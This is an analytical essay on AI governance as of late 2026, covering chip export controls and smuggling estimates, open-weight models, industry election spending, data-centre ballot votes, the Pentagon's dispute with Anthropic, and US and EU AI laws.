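Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that some reports link to smuggling. Within days, in the latest tightening of chip export controls, the government announced licence requirements for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion to other countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around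 the controls by renting chips in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

Huang was soon back in charge. He told a Senate committee on 3 December that Trump had called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Parts of the government have wanted Nvidia to sell more and others have wanted it to sell less, so chip controls are a poor example of a conflict between government and industry.

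### How many chips got through

Jensen Huang conceded at the hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

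The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say buyers diverted or couldn't account for, the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected cases. They also estimated how many dealers in China were selling banned chips and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

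Any estimate of how many chips are smuggled depends on the share that investigators detect. For example, 100,000 known smuggled chips would imply a true total of a million if investigators detect a tenth of them, but only 125,000 if they detect four-fifths. Most of the smuggling allegations also haven't been proved in court.

Trade statistics suggest the same thing. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but rarely by that much.

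Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for several secret training runs if one organisation had them all, but they are spread among many buyers.

This record may make a future treaty look harder to enforce than it would be. Reselling the banned chips is legal in China, so American officials have had to police the trade from outside. If China agreed to limits, its own police could go after the dealers. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it could hide chips much better than a dealer can.

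Export controls may also make chips harder to control by making their production less concentrated. China had good reason to build its own chip industry once it could no longer rely on American supplies. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A future inspector would have to track Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

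### What the compute gap has achieved

China remains far behind in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China lags partly because American controls on chipmaking machines make it expensive for the country to produce chips in bulk. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* lists unreliable software for Chinese chips as another reason.

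The gap between models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that the two countries' best models differ by only 2.7 per cent. Both findings can be true, because a few months of progress may add only a few per cent to a test score.

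Improving algorithms can explain much of this. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If American training runs were also seven times as large, China would match them once algorithms had become seven times as efficient. That would take about 21 months if efficiency tripled each year, or 6 months if it rose 60-fold each year. The actual lag of seven months is near the short end. Chinese companies can also learn from published research, and American companies use a lot of their compute to serve customers.

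Critics of the controls cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong and efficient model in January 2025. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed either way, because DeepSeek either didn't need American chips or managed to get them. But DeepSeek may have had enough chips to train one good model and too few to train more or to serve many customers. Nobody can observe how much further ahead Chinese developers would be without the controls.

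The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models. A limit on quantity matters in an economic or military contest, where a country may want millions of copies of a model, but it matters much less if one copy could help someone design a virus.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and once they are public, American chip controls do little to stop anyone from using them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. If that continues, anyone with a few chips could do by next spring what the leading closed models can do today.

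A developer can still decide not to publish a model. Chip controls could also delay or weaken the next Chinese model, but they can't recall one that has already been released. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to contain a model that had reached only a few people, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy.

Open models also have benefits that a ban would sacrifice. Huang argues that they help researchers examine AI and make it safer. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, but Tse and colleagues make a similar point about inspection. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would keep most of these benefits. To enforce it, governments would have to test each model before its release, and they would need the cooperation of China, where most of the leading open models are made.

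## Who has power over AI policy, and what has been restrained so far

Governments could probably track most AI chips and test open models before release if they chose to. As of December 2026, AI companies, their staff, armed forces and voters are all trying to influence that choice, mostly in the United States, where the largest developers are.

### How much the companies have at stake

Anthropic's share-sale filing gives an idea of how much money depends on AI's continued growth. The company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented extra computing power at short notice. The filing also lists about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

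Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments equals about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It may not have to pay all of that, since $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Spread evenly over 19 years, the total would be about $47 billion a year, and some of it would replace expensive short-term rentals. But Anthropic's costs already slightly exceed its revenue, so it needs its sales to hold steady and preferably keep growing.

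A rule that only slowed those sales could therefore hurt the company badly, and the chipmakers, builders and lenders it has contracts with would lose too. Collingridge worried about lock-in after a technology had spread, but some of the lock-in with AI comes earlier, because companies have signed contracts for computing power that isn't available yet.

Companies also have knowledge that governments lack. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that machine learning began in publicly funded universities. But by 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. The essay adds that government lawyers have been hopelessly outmatched when trying to apply existing competition and copyright law to technology companies.

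### Election money

The AI industry spends money on American elections through two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.

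Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms. Anthropic alone takes in that much in about ten hours, so the industry could easily afford more. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that both sides are also spending on state elections.

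The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally.

After that the networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most that Leading the Future's affiliates spent on a contested race was $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly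 not working.

He may be right, but the election results are weak evidence. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, where it could hardly change the outcome, and Republicans did badly overall. The spending may also work mostly as a threat. Sledge says it is modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign, which built up a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If an $8 million attack led 20 other legislators to drop their AI bills, the industry would have paid $400,000 per bill, and the effect would not appear in any election result. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

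### The votes against data centres

More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned.

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They sided against the data centres on 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Six cities banned data centres, and 12 limited how much power they could draw (Gault, 2026, *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers*).

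The ballot results exaggerate how hostile the country is to data centres, because a measure normally reaches the ballot only where people have already organised. A developer that loses in one town can also try another. Forty refusals may delay data centres and make them more expensive without much reducing the total number built.

The voters were not mainly worried about dangerous capabilities either. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists their concerns as electricity costs, local control and the pace of building. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years.

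Olson's argument about small groups helps to explain why this opposition succeeded. The people near a planned data centre are few, can find each other easily, and may each face noise and a higher electricity bill. Like the data centre's builders, they are a concentrated interest. An engineered pandemic could kill people anywhere, so its possible victims are too dispersed to organise as easily.

Anger over data centres may have affected bigger races too. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, lost his bid for a fourth term after courting data centres and accepting more than $9 million from donors connected with them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats win control of Congress. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and it is hard to know how many votes AI changed.

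### What the open letters asked for

The experts who signed letters in 2026 had different worries from the voters. Davenport's *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* reports that AI workers asked for tools to slow development in a July letter, and that 200 economists and executives, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for safeguards against large-scale job losses in another. Neither group demanded an immediate halt, and the economists' letter wasn't about dangerous capabilities.

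The AI workers' letter is somewhat more persuasive because many of its signatories would lose money in a slowdown. Davenport, a management professor, saw no reason for serious concern for years before changing his mind. But he expects no federal regulation of AI for several years, because he thinks the Trump administration favours the technology companies that support it financially. He also cites a Council on Foreign Relations survey of AI experts, in which 70 per cent thought a major accident was the most likely trigger for change. Reactor accidents prompted changes in nuclear policy in Italy and Germany.

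### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Armed forces and security agencies are customers with unusual power over their suppliers. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the US military but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion on the dispute, reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

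Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Anthropic also worries about reliability, and replies that AI isn't yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons and might kill the wrong people.

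Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it was suing when it made that estimate and had reason to choose a high figure. It has asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

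About three months after the designation, the same government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The two orders make more sense if the government wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI and more on everyone else's than if it was for or against restraint in general.

### The industry's case against restraint

Opponents of regulation argue that it would sacrifice benefits and let China take the lead, and that fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable.

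The benefits could be large, and delay can cause deaths and may hurt people who have little now the most. More than two billion people have no internet connection, and *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that many in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about being left behind. These are reasons to make AI widely available, which most of the proposed rules wouldn't prevent. A country can have AI tutors and medical software without allowing everyone to use a model that could help design a virus. It is harder to set rules when one model does both, because safeguards that block dangerous biology will also block some useful biology.

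Davenport writes that one of the industry's main reasons for going fast is the claim that China will build the technology if America doesn't. This fear influences policy whether or not it is justified. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad.

The argument that restraint would help China is stronger for some rules than for others. A long halt by the United States alone probably would help China, but a duty to report accidents would hardly slow an American developer. Davenport mentions two start-ups, Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, that are working on software to check whether models comply with any agreement between the two countries, though he admits that the rules it would check barely exist. In The Irish Times, Wolf finds some hope in public anxiety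 about AI, which he thinks might make regulation possible.

The complaint about state laws is stronger for small companies, which can't afford a lawyer in every state, than for frontier developers, the main targets of California's and New York's statutes.

### Who writes the American rules

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. With a penalty this small, it is hard to believe either that the law is ruinous or that the fine alone would stop a company from breaking it.

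Stricter bills were vetoed or weakened. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some disasters, after much of the industry opposed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated those maximums down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December 2025. The final act, like the law California did enact, relies mainly on disclosure and reporting and doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

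Even these laws have faced repeated attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order that December. Because an order can't repeal a state's law, he directed the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

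Congress could override state AI laws, but its members haven't agreed on what to offer in exchange. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

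The Democrats' victory in November probably protects the state laws for now. Smith doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to end but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Democratic senator Edward Markey has said that technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas can force companies to disclose what they know but can't make them stop anything, and President Trump can still veto legislation.

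### Europe bans one use and postpones other duties

The European Union tightened and loosened its AI Act in the same amendment. The amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants or rating borrowers now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

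The ban takes money from people who make nudification apps, and few politicians would want to defend them in public. Makers of general image generators have to add filters but keep their product. The high-risk duties would have required many respectable companies to document their systems, test them and arrange human oversight. The Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards weren't ready, which was true, but companies had also lobbied for more time.

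A clear line also makes a ban easier to write. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses Britain's rule against experimenting on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The rule worked partly because fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose and people could debate where to stop. Legislators can describe a nudification app in a sentence, but they would find it much harder to define unfair hiring software or a model with too much biological knowledge.

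### Limits that companies set themselves

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5.2 are voluntary. They cost the company some revenue, though customers it hasn't vetted can still buy Fable. They also hurt honest security researchers and biologists who don't qualify for access.

Anthropic's limits on its customers' cyber and biological work cost it relatively little, and the government wanted such safeguards. Its limits on weapons and surveillance may have cost it billions, because they interfered with something the government wanted to do. Anthropic itself decides whether to keep each limit, and outsiders can't easily check how well it vets its customers.

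### Government systems that agencies abandoned

Public bodies have given up AI and simpler automated systems more often than one might expect from the debate about frontier models. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 times that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused systems that made decisions or helped officials make them. It records the role of legal action, internal decisions and criticism from civil society in each case.

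Three well-known cases of restraint involve government systems used to assess welfare recipients and visa applicants. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Britain's Home Office dropped a program that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality after campaigners sued. Under its "robodebt" scheme, Australia's government compared welfare recipients' reported income with an average of their yearly earnings, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

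The agencies lost a way to save money or staff time, and their contractors lost some business. Most of these systems were much less valuable to a government than a weapon or a frontier model. Some also worked badly, so abandoning the 61 systems took less restraint than it might seem. The list doesn't show how many similar systems survived. Redden and colleagues stress that challenging a system already in use takes a lot of work and resources, and people on welfare usually have little time or money to spare.

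### Who lost, and who enforces

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who loses money or power | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification apps | In force | Makers of the apps | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Nobody yet | National authorities, later |
| California's frontier law | In force | Large developers, slightly | State attorney general |
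| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Large developers, slightly | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |
| Local limits on data centres | Voters approved nearly all of them | Data-centre builders, landowners | Local governments |
| Vetting for Mythos 5.2 | Voluntary | Anthropic, slightly, and unvetted researchers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Courts divided | Anthropic, and a Pentagon that wanted no limits | Anthropic, by refusing to sell |
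| Cancelled government systems | 61 cases by 2022 | Agencies and their contractors | Courts, oversight bodies and the agencies |

### How well the four explanations do

Competition best explains what is missing from the table. No American or European law forbids developers from training a model because it would be too capable, and fear of China is a large part of the reason. The local votes are harder to explain this way. Voters refused data centres even though towns compete for investment and tax revenue, and a neighbouring town may collect the money they turned down. Competition may still undermine these refusals if the data centres are built elsewhere.

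The industry view predicts the details of the legislation fairly well. Legislators banned nudification apps, whose makers had few political allies, but gave respectable software companies a postponement. New York cut the fines in its law by 90% before the governor signed it. But the industry is divided, and it couldn't get state laws overridden even with the president's support. Anthropic's refusal to sell to the Pentagon without conditions is also hard to explain on this view, because it put a lot of revenue at risk. The company's reputation for caution may attract other customers and staff, but if a vague gain in reputation counts as profit, no refusal could contradict the view.

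The Pentagon's behaviour is close to what the ruler view predicts. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments also exempted themselves. The reason governments gave up the cancelled systems is less clear. Most of those systems handled ordinary administration, such as benefits and visas, so losing them didn't endanger anyone's hold on power, and keeping an unpopular one might have done so. Abbott's defeat could matter more, because if governors conclude that he lost his job over data centres, they will have a selfish reason to restrain data centres, even if electricity bills had little effect on the result.

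Norms help explain the nudification ban, because lawmakers found the apps intolerable even though people paid for them. Norms also explain Anthropic's refusal at least as well as profit does. Public disapproval has been much less effective against dangerous capabilities. Experts who worried about the models themselves could only write letters, and the most influential voters were angry about land and power bills instead.

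None of the four explanations accounts for the judges' decisions. Within a month, two courts ruled differently on designations of the same company, because the statutes differed and the judges viewed the Pentagon's motives differently. Comin and Hobijn treat effective courts as an obstacle to companies that want to buy favours, but in these cases the courts were deciding what the government could do. The Dutch court took away a surveillance tool that the Dutch government wanted to keep, and the appeals court in Washington let the US government punish a supplier for imposing restrictions.
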